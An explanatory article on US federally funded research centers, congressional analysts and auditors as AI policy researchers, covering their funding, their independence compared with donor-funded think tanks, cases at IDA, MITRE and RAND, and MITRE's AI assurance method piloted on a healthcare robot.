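# Federally funded research centers and in-government analysts as AI policy researchers

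## Federal research centers, congressional analysts and auditors: who they are and whom they serve

Governments pay for much of the research on artificial intelligence (AI) that their own officials read. In the United States, much of it comes from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are research organizations that the government funds but whose staff work for a contractor, such as a university or the nonprofit companies MITRE and RAND. Congress also has its own analysts and auditors in the Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and several other countries have parliamentary offices that do similar work for their legislators. These organizations' work on AI includes a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, audits of how agencies use AI, and studies of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

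CRS is part of the Library of Congress. Its analysts work only for Congress, answering questions from members and committees and writing background reports on subjects likely to come up. GAO also belongs to the legislative branch, but it mainly audits federal agencies. Its staff check how agencies spend money and run programs, and tell the agencies what to fix. Parliamentary offices, such as Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, brief legislators on science and often write technology assessments, which are studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the choices it leaves open.

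It is useful to compare these bodies with philanthropic think tanks, which are policy research organizations funded by foundations and private donors. A reader of an AI report from any of them would want to know who asked for it, who paid for it, who else can see it, and whether its writers were free to recommend what should happen next.

| Body | Who sets the question | Who pays | Who sees the answer | May it recommend action? |
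|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFRDC | The sponsoring agency, or another agency with the sponsor's consent | Federal agencies, under contract | The agency, and the public if the agency agrees | Yes |
| CRS | Members and committees of Congress, or analysts anticipating them | Congress | The requester alone for confidential memos, everyone for general reports | No |
| GAO | Congressional committees, laws that order a study, or GAO's own head | Congress | Everyone, apart from classified or sensitive reports | Yes |
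| Parliamentary office | Legislators, committees or a governing board | The parliament | Usually everyone | Rarely; many set out options |
| Philanthropic think tank | Its own researchers, within what donors will fund | Foundations and private donors | Usually everyone | Yes |

Some organizations fit more than one row of the table. RAND, for instance, runs federal centers and also does other work funded by donors, so a RAND report could belong in the first row or the last.

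CRS and GAO have both written about FFRDCs, and their reports show how the two agencies differ. In 2022 GAO found that the Pentagon office in charge of its centers did not have yearly access to information on how well they performed. GAO recommended that the next version of the Pentagon's instruction on FFRDCs require each part of the department that sponsors a center to provide that information annually. In the CRS report *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, Gallo (2026) relays GAO's finding and recommendation but adds no recommendations of its own. Gallo describes complaints that the Department of Energy supervises its laboratories too loosely and complaints that it micromanages them, lists five issues that Congress might care about, and leaves the choice to Congress.

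### What makes a research center an FFRDC

The definition of an FFRDC comes from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for most of what the US government buys, and for decades it was in section 35.017. Under that section, an agency may set up an FFRDC only for a special long-term research need that neither its own staff nor existing contractors can meet as effectively. Unlike an ordinary contractor, the center gets access to government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, and to government employees and facilities. In return for this access, the center may not compete with companies for federal work. The agreement runs for up to five years, and the agency can renew it for up to five years at a time.

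The sponsor is the agency that sets up a center, approves its work and decides whether to renew it. The operator is the organization that runs the center. People say "MITRE" or "RAND" when they mean one of the several centers each operates, which is confusing because each center has its own sponsor.

In many cases, the five-year arrangement is close to permanent. Before each renewal, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, how well the center has stayed objective, and whether its management controls costs. The head of the agency then signs off. Centers are usually renewed, and Gallo notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. The regulation encourages long relationships on the theory that stability attracts good staff and lets them learn what the sponsor needs.

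The ban on competing applies to the center but not to its operator's other businesses, so a parent company can bid for federal work that its FFRDC may not. The center itself may bid to operate an FFRDC. It may also work for agencies other than its sponsor if the private sector cannot supply what they want.

The regulation also requires each center to act in the public interest "with objectivity and independence", to be free of organizational conflicts of interest and to disclose its affairs fully to the sponsor. It is less clear whether a contract can secure a center's independence from the agency that pays it.

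The government is rewriting the entire FAR, so the text and numbering of section 35.017 may have changed. The council that maintains the regulation posted a new version of the part on research contracts on July 24, 2025 (*New Model Deviation Text Posted*, 2025). A side-by-side comparison by the law firm Crowell, *far part 35 crosswalk*, shows the old section split into nine, numbered 35.401 to 35.409.

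The council's new text, *FAR Overhaul*, keeps all four elements: the unmet need, the access, the renewable five-year term and the ban on competing. Most of the edits to the definition put it in plainer language. The old wording, which was still in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* section in early 2026, referred to needs that "existing in-house or contractor resources" could not meet as effectively. The new wording changes "in-house" to "Government" and shortens access "beyond that which is common to the normal contractual relationship" to "special access".

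The new text is not yet permanent. The council posted it in 2025 as a "model deviation", an interim text that agencies adopt one by one in place of the official regulation. Virtually all of them have done so, according to the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). The council formally proposed to make the rewrite permanent on September 18, 2026, took comments until October 19, and gave no date for a final rule. Wiley also warns, in *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), that the formal proposals for the FAR as a whole have gone further than the interim texts. Agencies therefore use the definition above for now, and the final rule could change it, though nothing in the interim text suggests that it will.

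### From wartime laboratories to 41 centers

The model grew out of the Second World War, when the government needed scientists quickly but civil service rules on hiring and pay made it hard to hire them. Contractors could recruit more freely. Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, now two of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, began as part of the project to build the atomic bomb. The Navy's wartime Operations Research Group became the Center for Naval Analyses.

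Sources disagree about when the earliest centers were founded. Gallo cites Lincoln Laboratory, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as an example of a laboratory that the military created during the war to develop radar. DoD's list, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers*, dates it to 1951. MITRE's primer, *FFRDCs*, gives the same date and traces the laboratory back to MIT's wartime Radiation Laboratory. The 1951 date is surely right for Lincoln, and the wartime radar work was done by its predecessor. MITRE also calls RAND the first FFRDC and dates it to 1947, while DoD's list dates the Center for Naval Analyses to 1942. Which came first depends on whether a wartime forerunner counts.

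The government adopted the name FFRDC in November 1967, replacing "Federal Contract Research Centers". The memorandum that changed the name also set criteria, including that a center get at least 70% of its funding from the federal government and have a relationship of about five years or more with its sponsoring agency. A 1984 policy letter updated the rules, and they were added to the FAR in 1990.

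By MITRE's count, the number of centers peaked at 74 in 1969. It has fallen since, as companies and government staff took over more of the work. Some centers, such as the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, became university affiliated research centers, a related category with looser rules on competition. Others gave up their federally funded center status so they could bid against industry. Departures still happen occasionally. A center for modernizing the federal courts' systems lost its status in January 2021, and the Green Bank Observatory rejoined the National Radio Astronomy Observatory in October 2024.

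Every year since 1993, Congress has used the defense appropriations bill to bar the Pentagon from establishing new FFRDCs. The Pentagon's newest FFRDCs, the Software Engineering Institute and RAND's National Defense Research Institute, both date from 1984. The Pentagon therefore has no dedicated FFRDC for AI and cannot readily create one. It sends its AI questions to centers it founded for other purposes, some of which predate the term "artificial intelligence".

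### Three types, and which of them writes policy analysis

As of February 2026, there were 41 FFRDCs with 12 sponsoring agencies. The Department of Energy sponsors 16 of them, the Pentagon 10, the National Science Foundation five, the Department of Homeland Security three, and the Department of Health and Human Services two. NASA, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Transportation and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sponsor one each. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Social Security Administration jointly sponsor the remaining one.

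The official classification, which the Pentagon devised and the National Science Foundation applies to the whole government, sorts the centers by what they do:

- **Research and development laboratories** (26) develop and prototype new technology. Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute are in this group.
- **Study and analysis centers** (10) advise on policy and strategy. Half of them serve the Pentagon: three RAND centers, the Center for Naval Analyses, and the studies center of the Institute for Defense Analyses.
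- **Systems engineering and integration centers** (5) help an agency to specify a complex system, choose a design, and test whether the result works. MITRE's National Security Engineering Center is one, and the Aerospace Corporation's is another.

The ten study centers are the place to start for policy analysis, and the other 31 for built or tested technology. These labels are only a rough guide, because they apply to centers and an operator can run more than one type. The Institute for Defense Analyses, for example, runs a study center for the Pentagon and a laboratory for the National Security Agency. MITRE's big defense center is officially an engineering center, but MITRE also publishes advice on federal AI policy.

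### How much money, and how little of it is identifiably for AI

The 41 centers spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025*. Federal agencies supplied 98.4% of it. Nonprofit organizations supplied $44 million, just over 0.1%, so the centers depend very little on donors. Spending held steady only in current dollars, rising 0.34%, and fell about 2.4% after inflation.

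Gallo calculates that FFRDCs performed 17% of federally funded research and development in fiscal 2024, up from 5% in 1953.

These figures cover all research at the centers, not just AI. The biggest spenders include Sandia ($4.7 billion) and Los Alamos ($4.1 billion), where nuclear weapons are a core mission, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The Department of Energy accounts for 58% of the federal money. The statistics center collects spending by source of funds, by type of cost, and by whether the research is basic, applied or experimental development. It does not collect spending by subject, so one cannot calculate an AI budget from these totals.

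The centers that specialize in policy analysis are among the smaller ones by spending. Twelve centers spent more than $1 billion each, for a combined $25.5 billion, or about 80% of the total. These include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center and Lincoln Laboratory, but no study and analysis centers. The Center for Naval Analyses and all the RAND and Institute for Defense Analyses centers are among the remaining 29, which together spent about $6.3 billion.

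Each year Congress limits how much technical work the defense FFRDCs may do for the Pentagon, measured in years of staff time (staff-years). The Pentagon's list puts the current ceiling at 6,053 staff-years and the study centers' share at 1,148, or 19%. AI is one of many subjects that share has to cover, along with others such as shipbuilding and personnel. Sponsors ask for far more work than the ceiling allows, and Pentagon officials told GAO in 2018 that some of it is postponed to later years as a result.

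### Neighbors that are easy to mistake for FFRDCs

Government-run laboratories are the organizations that look most like FFRDCs. The Navy runs the Naval Research Laboratory directly, for example, and most of its scientists are civil servants. Despite their name, 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are FFRDCs, and contractors pay their scientists. The Pentagon, which now also uses the name Department of War, treats the groups as distinct. *OUSW(R&E) Publishes Findings, Recommendations on DOW R&D Reform* (Bennet, 2026) describes a 90-day review that the department finished in June 2026. The review team made 30 site visits to in-house laboratories and also assessed the FFRDCs and the university centers. It recommended, among other things, that the three groups communicate better with one another.

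The 15 university affiliated research centers, or UARCs, all have military sponsors. Like FFRDCs, they have long-term relationships with their sponsors and access to sensitive information. Unlike an FFRDC, a UARC must belong to a university and have education as part of its mission, and it has more freedom to compete for contracts. Supervision is also more local, because the military service or agency that sponsors a UARC handles both policy and contract oversight. In fiscal 2023, federal commitments to individual UARCs ranged from $355,000 to $963 million.

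Consulting firms and other commercial contractors also do plenty of analysis for the same agencies. They compete for each job, answer to owners or shareholders, and may have products to sell. A firm that sells software, for example, has a conflict of interest when it advises an agency on which software to buy. FFRDCs sell no products, and the Pentagon goes beyond the FAR by allowing only nonprofits to operate its centers. This difference matters most in work closely tied to decisions reserved for officials. MITRE's primer cites a 2011 White House policy letter that lets FFRDCs do such work. The letter's examples include drafting policy documents, helping to prepare budgets and evaluating companies' bids.

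The firms' trade association, the Professional Services Council, argued in 2012 that private companies had become at least as good as the FFRDCs at systems engineering, and that many were free of conflicts of interest. If so, some of the FFRDCs' work fails the regulation's test, which requires a need that contractors cannot meet as effectively. The Defense Business Board, a panel of business leaders that advises the Pentagon, largely agreed in 2016, finding that for-profit companies could now provide most of the technical services that once only an FFRDC could. But it still saw sound, mostly nontechnical reasons to use the centers in many cases: they avoid conflicts of interest, can handle competitors' confidential information, and have long experience with a sponsor's problems.

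## Independence under a government contract compared with philanthropic funding

The regulation requires FFRDCs to be independent, and philanthropic think tanks usually call themselves independent too, but the word can refer to at least four freedoms: to choose research questions, to reach findings the funder will dislike, to publish those findings, and to stay in business afterwards. Having one of these freedoms does not guarantee the others. For example, an analyst at a defense center might write a blunt report on a failing program but be unable to publish it because it is classified, while a think tank might publish whatever it likes for three years and then lose its only large grant.

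| Freedom | FFRDC | Philanthropic think tank |
|---|---|---|
| To choose the question | Low: the sponsor approves every project and requests most of them | Medium: researchers propose subjects, but donors decide which ones get money |
| To reach an unwelcome finding | High about companies, lower about the sponsor's own programs | High about government, lower about the donor's central beliefs |
| To publish it | Low to medium: the agency controls the release of sensitive work | High |
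| To survive having done so | High for the center, low for any one line of work | Depends on how many donors it has |

These scores are rough judgments. The scores for unwelcome findings are the least certain, because nobody can count the conclusions that analysts softened or never wrote down.

### Why a contract might protect honesty

Defenders of the FFRDC model, such as MITRE in its primer, first point out that the centers have no products to sell and, in most cases, no shareholders. GAO's *Federal Research* (2019), a review of the Pentagon's five study centers, gives the example of a study the Army wanted in 2016 on how long-term budget trends would affect its capabilities. The work required knowledge of defense planning scenarios, which would have given a company an advantage over its competitors. The Army gave the study to RAND's Arroyo Center, which does not compete with companies.

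A center with no products has no reason to favor one supplier over another, but the federal government covers most of its payroll, so it has a strong reason to keep its sponsor happy. Officials in the Pentagon's acquisition office told GAO that a sponsor has a degree of control over a center's business affairs, which can limit the risk of conflicts of interest. That control may limit industry's influence, but it also makes it harder for the center to stand up to the sponsor. Anyone who reads a study from RAND's Project Air Force at least knows that the Air Force paid for it and can allow for slanted findings, whereas nobody can allow for an analyst's undisclosed shares. But knowing who paid does not help with studies that the sponsor never ordered.

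Long contracts are supposed to make it safe for analysts to be candid, because they don't have to keep competing for new work. RAND has run Project Air Force since 1946, and MITRE has run the Federal Aviation Administration's center since 1990, according to Gallo. Germany's parliament has a similar arrangement with the institute that runs its technology assessment office.

But the long-term agreement covers only the center, not its individual projects. Offices called "work sponsors" request and fund studies one at a time, and they can stop paying. They also rate the results. The Air Force, for example, asks them to rate the value of Project Air Force's work from 1 to 10. In GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022), the sponsor of one center said that a rating of three out of five or lower prompts a discussion of whether the center needs to correct something. An office that disliked a study's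 conclusion could give the study a low rating for quality. GAO did not report any case of this, and one low rating would matter little at a large center such as the Software Engineering Institute, whose sponsor surveyed 91 work sponsors.

The claim that privileged access produces better evidence has some direct support, though it rests on the research centers' own opinion. GAO examined a streamlined process for giving FFRDC researchers sensitive data, covering 33 projects. Eleven were complete, and the centers behind the completed projects in GAO's sample said they had been able to give the Pentagon more robust analysis. Another 11 dropped out after the researchers found they did not need the data.

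Special access to information probably helps a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) less with AI than with missiles. Much of the evidence about the most capable AI models belongs to the companies that train them, and an FFRDC has no special right to see it unless the company is a government supplier.

The agency that grants a center access also controls what the center may release. Outsiders cannot check an analysis if they cannot see the data. Defenders answer that a secret finding that reaches the right official can do more good than a public one that no official reads, which is true if that official wants to act on it.

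A center with a standing tie to its sponsor should also find it easier to get the sponsor to consider its findings, and GAO's 2019 review lists several studies that the Pentagon acted on. In 2010, for example, Project Air Force found that the Air Force should consolidate its aircraft repair facilities. According to the Air Force, the study helped it make decisions that saved up to $300 million a year. A 2013 RAND study of cost overruns contributed to changes in how the Pentagon estimates weapon costs.

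These examples come from satisfied customers, though, and some came from the centers themselves. The Air Force's 2015 review of Project Air Force highlighted 28 of 207 projects, and an official told GAO that RAND had collected those 28. In 2019 neither the Pentagon's central office nor the sponsors tracked whether the study centers' recommendations were carried out, although Project Air Force had started tracking its own in 2015.

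The centers are also heard mostly on subjects that the sponsor chooses. Between fiscal 2013 and 2017, the five study centers began about 600 projects a year for the Pentagon, about 93% of them at its request. An agency that chooses the question still does not always get the answer it hoped for. Congress also offsets the sponsor's control a little by ordering studies itself. In fiscal 2017, for example, Project Air Force began an independent review of an aircrew program that a defense act required.

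### IDA and the weapons-testing office

In 2025 the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) learned that a long contract does little to protect any one line of work. IDA supplied technical analysis to the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks how weapons perform under realistic conditions. Congress created the office in 1983 because lawmakers believed they lacked clear information on whether expensive weapons worked.

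On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to cut its civilian staff from 118 to 30 and ended all of its contractor support. IDA's president, the retired Air Force general Norton Schwartz, soon told his staff that he had received a notice ending all IDA tasks for the office. According to CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, Schwartz wrote that the loss of funding affected all of IDA and that the institute could not sustain its staffing. A spokesman confirmed that IDA would reduce its workforce but said it had not yet dismissed anyone. IDA had considered such an outcome unlikely.

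Hegseth called much of the office's work redundant and nonessential, and estimated that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had cost about $377 million a year to run. In an October 2025 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, cited press reports that the cuts were retaliation. According to those reports, the office had angered the Pentagon's leaders by putting Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, on its oversight list. Roger Wicker, the committee's Republican chairman, also questioned the cuts, telling reporters that they would reverse congressional policy.

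Even if the press reports were right, the target was the Pentagon's testing office, and IDA lost the work because that office, its customer, lost its budget. This still counts against the theory that long contracts make candor safe, since IDA's frankness about weapons was useful only while the Pentagon kept an office that wanted to hear it.

DoD lists the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment as the sponsor of IDA's main study center. The testing office was also never IDA's formal sponsor, so the Pentagon could end the testing work without deciding whether to keep the center or conducting the comprehensive review that the regulation requires before a renewal.

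The Pentagon had come to depend on IDA too. IDA managed the raw data from weapons tests, and the testing office's remaining staff told GAO that they lost access to it for roughly two months, according to an August 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raises the question of whether the Pentagon needs its own store of test data instead of relying on IDA's.

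By mid-2026 the relationship had at least partly recovered. IDA still ran three FFRDCs in February, and in June GAO wrote that IDA's main study center provides contracted analysis to the testing office. In the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, Congress required the Pentagon to request enough money for the testing office to do its job, including money for contracts with FFRDCs. Warren and Norcross wrote in August that the Pentagon was not meeting these requirements. It is unclear how much of IDA's old work has returned or how many of its analysts have left.

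The same office's freedom to publish then came into question in the summer of 2026, when the Pentagon took the office's public annual reports off its website. The reports were the office's own, not IDA's, but they were where the public could read the test findings. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reports that a defense official said adversaries could use AI tools to build detailed profiles of American military weaknesses from them. The worry is plausible, since AI is good at piecing together scattered public facts. But many of the reports had been public for years, so removing them would not keep them from anyone who had already made copies.

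Much of the public criticism of the removal came from donor-funded groups. The Project On Government Oversight, a nonprofit watchdog, found in mid-August that the files were still online though the links to them were gone, and posted its own copies. By the end of the month, Defense News reported that readers needed a Defense Department access card. An analyst at another nonprofit, Taxpayers for Common Sense, told reporters that officials knew Golden Dome would not perform well in real tests.

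Neither group needed the Pentagon's permission to speak, but neither has the test data that IDA managed, and a confident prediction about how interceptors will perform is hard to check without it. In this case, at least, IDA's analysts had the best evidence but were the least free to publish it.

### MITRE's cancelled contracts

In April 2025, MITRE told the state of Virginia that it would lay off 442 people in McLean. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, claimed to have cancelled 11 MITRE contracts worth $28.5 million. The contracts were with the Department of Homeland Security and civilian agencies, including the Internal Revenue Service, the National Institutes of Health and the Social Security Administration. JoJack (2025), in *NoVa govcon firm Mitre to lay off 442 employees*, cautions that reporters had found many mistakes in DOGE's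 data.

The cancellations look too small to explain the layoffs on their own. According to Gallo's figures, MITRE's six FFRDCs spent about $2.4 billion of federal research money in fiscal 2024, so the $28.5 million in canceled contracts is a little over 1% of a year's spending. The 442 jobs cut were more than 4% of a workforce of about 10,000. The comparison is crude because a contract's value can cover several years, but spreading the $28.5 million over those years would widen the gap.

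MITRE's chief executive, Mark Peters, said in Nextgov's *Industry layoffs mount as cancelled contracts and DOGE efforts take hold* that some of MITRE's layoffs were in consulting work it had drifted into over the years, and others were in areas where it expected work to shrink. He said MITRE had already begun moving back toward running its centers and doing "hard engineering", and the contract cancellations sped this up.

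Contractors had complained for years that FFRDCs were taking ordinary consulting jobs, and Peters's account partly supports the complaint. If MITRE's work had come to look like a consultancy's, other companies could have done some of it, and FFRDCs are not meant for such work. A cut to that kind of work is also weak evidence that the government was punishing MITRE for its advice.

MITRE still operated all six of its centers in February 2026, more than any other organization. Peters was still in charge that August, when MITRE named the head of a new Center for Engineering and Analysis (MITRE, 2026). MITRE has several sponsors, and losing work from some of them did not threaten the rest. IDA was more exposed to such losses, and its president said that losing one customer affected the whole institute.

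### What the auditors checked

GAO's 2019 review is the best evidence that the conflict-of-interest rules are applied in practice. All five defense study centers had policies in line with the regulation and the Pentagon's instruction. IDA screens staff when it hires them and again at the start of each project, and it may waive a holding in a single company if it is worth less than $15,000. A RAND employee who inherited stock during a project sold it. The Center for Naval Analyses moved an employee to another project because the employee's spouse worked for the Navy, which shows that the rules can cover ties to the client as well as to industry.

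GAO reached this finding by reading policies and interviewing people at the Pentagon and the centers. It did not try to measure whether studies' conclusions differed when the sponsor had a stake in the answer. Screening an analyst's investments can catch a personal conflict, but it does not address the conflict that arises when the analyst's center relies on the agency under study.

In its 2022 review, GAO also explained why the Pentagon's central research office lacked yearly information on the centers' performance. The sponsors assessed every center at least once a year but did not have to share the results with the office, which had also met resistance when it asked for data on spending by project. The sponsors of six centers said they struggled to measure whether the work made a difference. Some relied instead on customer surveys, which measure satisfaction with a study rather than its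 accuracy.

The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to share the information yearly. In June 2025 it told GAO that the new policy was under review and due out that fiscal year. GAO's website still listed the recommendation as open after that update, and in May 2026 Gallo still described yearly sharing as something Congress could order.

Companies object most to the lack of competition. The law exempts FFRDCs from the usual requirement for open bidding, and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 1997 that the exemption was not justified for much of their work. GAO found that all of the sponsors had considered alternatives, as required, but some of the reasoning favored the incumbent. A firm hired by the Navy found 1,645 possible alternatives to the Center for Naval Analyses and narrowed them to 21. Each had the skills and experience for its own area, but none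 covered every area, so the Navy kept the center. An organization that has done all of an agency's analysis for decades will nearly always win by that standard.

Trade groups also argue that the ban on competing is not strict enough. In an older Federal News Network article, John Weiler of the IT Acquisition Advisory Council called MITRE the worst offender, accusing it of doing research for agencies and then bidding for the work of implementing it. Competitors worry because the ban does not cover an operator's other businesses.

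Opening the contracts to competition takes time and money. Under pressure from Congress, the Department of Energy moved from rarely competing its laboratory contracts to doing so routinely. The department estimated in 2009 that a competition took about 18 months of staff time and cost each bidder $3 million to $5 million. It also said that in most cases the new contractors did not outperform the old ones. That weakens the argument that competition would improve FFRDCs, though the department was judging its own contracts. It also suggests why a sponsor might put up with a mediocre center.

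### The staff-year ceiling

Congress imposed the staff-year ceiling on the defense centers during the 1990s because it was concerned that the Pentagon was using them inefficiently. A staff-year is 1,810 hours of paid technical work. The ceiling was 5,750 staff-years from fiscal 2013 to 2017 and rose to 6,030 in 2018, but the study centers' share stayed at 1,125. That share is now 1,148. The limit does not apply to intelligence programs or to work for other agencies. The Defense Business Board, which reviewed the arrangement in 2016, could not tell how rigorously the Pentagon divides the total among its centers.

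Pentagon offices want more work from the centers than the ceiling allows. This should help the centers' independence, because a center that loses one customer should be able to find another already waiting. It did not protect IDA in 2025, probably because a replacement customer needs money for the work as well as a question to study.

Scarcity also gives the sponsor more power, because the sponsor decides which requests go first. A study of a danger that may be years away, as some AI risks may be, has to compete with requests from offices that need an answer this year. If the sponsor puts the study behind those requests, it may not get done unless another agency or a donor pays for it.

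### Donor money and the case of RAND

The main strength of philanthropic funding is that it can pay for studies no agency has ordered. A foundation can support work on a risk before officials consider it urgent, or on whether an agency is part of the problem. The researchers can publish without clearance, and anyone can read and criticize what they write. They can also switch topics quickly, without waiting for a sponsor's approval or an allocation of staff-years.

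The risks of philanthropic funding come from who the donors are and how they choose grantees. A foundation can fund people who already share its concerns and rarely produce findings it dislikes, so it seldom needs to press a researcher to change a conclusion. It can also decline to renew a grant without a public explanation, and it has no equivalent of the five-year review or GAO's audits. In a small field with few large donors, several think tanks may agree partly because the same donor chose them all. A reader who treats their views as independent will overestimate how much support an idea has.

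RAND is hard to place in this comparison because it receives both government and philanthropic funding. Its four FFRDCs spent about $235 million of federal research money in fiscal 2024. In 2023, RAND also received more than $15 million for AI and biosecurity from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. That December, Politico reported on the grants and on RAND staff's role in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, an idea that Open Philanthropy and groups it funded also favored.

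Critics thought that a donor who strongly believed advanced AI might cause a catastrophe was gaining influence through an institution that officials trusted to be neutral. Moskovitz had also invested in the AI company Anthropic, so a commercial interest could have come in through the donor even though RAND had nothing to sell. RAND replied that government officials had asked it for analysis of catastrophic AI risks, and that ignoring them would have been irresponsible.

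RAND's reply is a good answer to the charge that a donor invented the subject, but it does not settle whether the money changed how much attention RAND gave to catastrophe compared with other AI problems, such as discrimination or faulty government software. A donor is most likely to influence the choice of subject, and that influence cannot be detected from any single report.

There is some evidence that RAND remained free to report inconvenient results. In one of its risk studies, an experiment published in January 2024, the chatbots of the time gave no significant help in planning a biological attack. Someone trying to raise the alarm about AI would have preferred the opposite result. This counts against the idea that funders bought RAND's conclusions, though one study cannot show that RAND was equally free in all the others.

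The federal conflict rules could also apply to donor funding. Under the Pentagon's rules, a personal conflict of interest can include other research funding that an employee receives, and RAND's three defense centers share a single company-wide policy. The rules could therefore cover a researcher who works on a donor's AI project and then advises the Air Force on AI. But the examples RAND gave GAO in 2019 concerned inherited stock and a spouse's job, and GAO's review came four years before the dispute.

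Receiving both government and philanthropic money may make RAND as a whole harder for funders to pressure. The Open Philanthropy grants came to roughly 6% of what its four federal centers spend in a year, so RAND could keep operating if it lost that donor. A research group inside RAND that depends mainly on such grants is in a weaker position, much like an IDA team that worked only for the testing office. Knowing who funded a particular RAND report on AI is therefore more useful for judging it than knowing who funds RAND overall.

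## MITRE's AI assurance method and its advice on federal AI policy

MITRE has developed a method for checking whether an AI system is fit for a particular job. It calls the idea behind the method AI assurance, and has urged the government to adopt it since 2023. MITRE's policy papers span two administrations with very different views on regulating AI, so they offer some evidence on whether an organization that depends on government contracts changes its advice when the administration changes.

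### What AI assurance covers

AI assurance is the process of finding, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system in a particular use, so that people have grounds to rely on it. Robbins, Eris and colleagues (2024) give MITRE's fullest account in *AI Assurance*. They count poor performance as a risk alongside physical harm, so a safe tool that wastes its users' time can still fall short.

Assurance overlaps with testing, certification and alignment. Testing measures how a system behaves, such as how often a medical device misreads a pulse. An assurance team also decides which failures matter, what to do about them and who will watch for them later. Certification is a regulator's decision to allow a system into use, which can be based on the evidence an assurance team gathers. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A well-aligned system could still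 be unfit for a hospital because its camera works badly in dim rooms, and a system could be fit for one narrow hospital task even though nobody knows what it would do with more freedom.

MITRE ties assurance to a specific use, and Robbins and colleagues doubt that assuring AI "in a general sense" is feasible. This approach makes sense for a robot or a drone but leaves a gap for general-purpose models. A hospital that builds a tool on a chatbot can assess its own tool, but it can't easily find out whether the underlying model would help someone plan an attack. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the general risks of such models may already be well understood. That was optimistic in June 2024, five months after RAND's experiment on chatbots and biological attacks.

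*The AI Assurance Landscape* (Ward, Stanley and colleagues, 2024) condenses about 50 frameworks and reports into 11 categories, including safety, security, privacy and equity, and 66 specific needs, to help teams think of what might go wrong. Many of the frameworks defined the same term differently or did not define it at all, so a developer and an agency that both promise a "robust" system may mean different things. The sources date from mid-2023 or earlier, so the list predates most of today's AI agents.

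### The four steps, applied to a healthcare robot

MITRE tried the method on five systems: a policy search tool, a tool that recommends courses of action, an augmented reality microscope, a biometric system and a healthcare robot. Robbins and colleagues describe the robot in the most detail. It drives to a patient's room, measures vital signs with a camera and enters them in the patient's medical record. MITRE's team assessed the prototype while developing it.

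The first step is to **discover assurance needs**. The team describes what the system is for, who will use it, what it will interact with and how someone might misuse it, then lists what could go wrong. The robot's list included wasting patients' and clinicians' time, a concern that a conventional safety analysis might miss. The team treated this as a fault because patients and clinicians have to accept the robot.

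Next the team **characterizes and prioritizes risks**, estimating how likely and severe each one is and how much it would interfere with the system's job. Two hazards stood out for the robot. It could mistake one patient for another, which might put readings in the wrong record and lead to the wrong treatment. The team also expected it to get lost often, though this would usually do no worse than delay care.

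The team then **evaluates risks** by measuring them. A full evaluation tests each component alone, then the whole system, then the system with users and in realistic conditions. Early in development, showing people a paper mock-up may be enough. The robot's evaluation supported the earlier estimates for both hazards.

The last step is to **manage risks** by avoiding, reducing, sharing or transferring them, and to document whatever risk remains. MITRE's team redesigned the robot's software so that it would mix up patients only if several unlikely, independent failures happened at once. The team also added a second positioning system, which Robbins and colleagues compare to indoor GPS, to detect when the robot was lost.

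These fixes added new parts that could fail, so the team repeated the process on the completed robot and found 58 relevant risks. The team tested the robot offline, in simulation, on the physical machine and with human participants, and concluded that the risks were adequately controlled, though some components could still be improved. Robbins and colleagues give no failure rates. The protection against mixing up patients depends on the checks failing independently, and two checks that used the same camera, for example, could fail together.

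The team records all this in an AI Assurance Plan, which has 13 components. Some list who does each task and who approves it, and others describe the system, its requirements and its risks. The rest cover the period after release, including how to monitor the system, control changes to it and handle incidents. For the robot, MITRE drafted the post-release part but did not carry it out. The pilot therefore shows how the method can improve a design, but not whether the plan would keep a robot safe through years of software updates.

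### What the pilots found, and the missing evidence on failures

MITRE's lessons from the five pilots were mostly about running the process. A single fault could lead to several harms, each of which could also have other causes, so fixing one fault did not necessarily remove the danger. Developers, users and AI specialists had different priorities and used different words for the same things. The report from the first step was useful even if the team stopped there.

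Some problems also had no suitable metric. In one pilot, the designers had not captured enough expert knowledge of the subject, which limited the validity of the system's outputs. This complicates efforts to automate assurance, because a system can do well on the available tests and still reflect a poor understanding of the job.

In March 2026 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published the results of further pilots with MITRE, this time using real cases from medical research. NIH (2026) reports that researchers lacked clear guidance, standard benchmarks and shared testing tools, and often built their own at considerable cost. NIH and MITRE recommended creating a collaborative AI assurance lab to supply all three. The need is plausible. NIH counted 124 AI use cases in fiscal 2025, up from 82 a year earlier, while its staff shrank by more than 4,000, according to Federal News Network's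 *NIH expands AI pilots amid staffing reductions* (2026).

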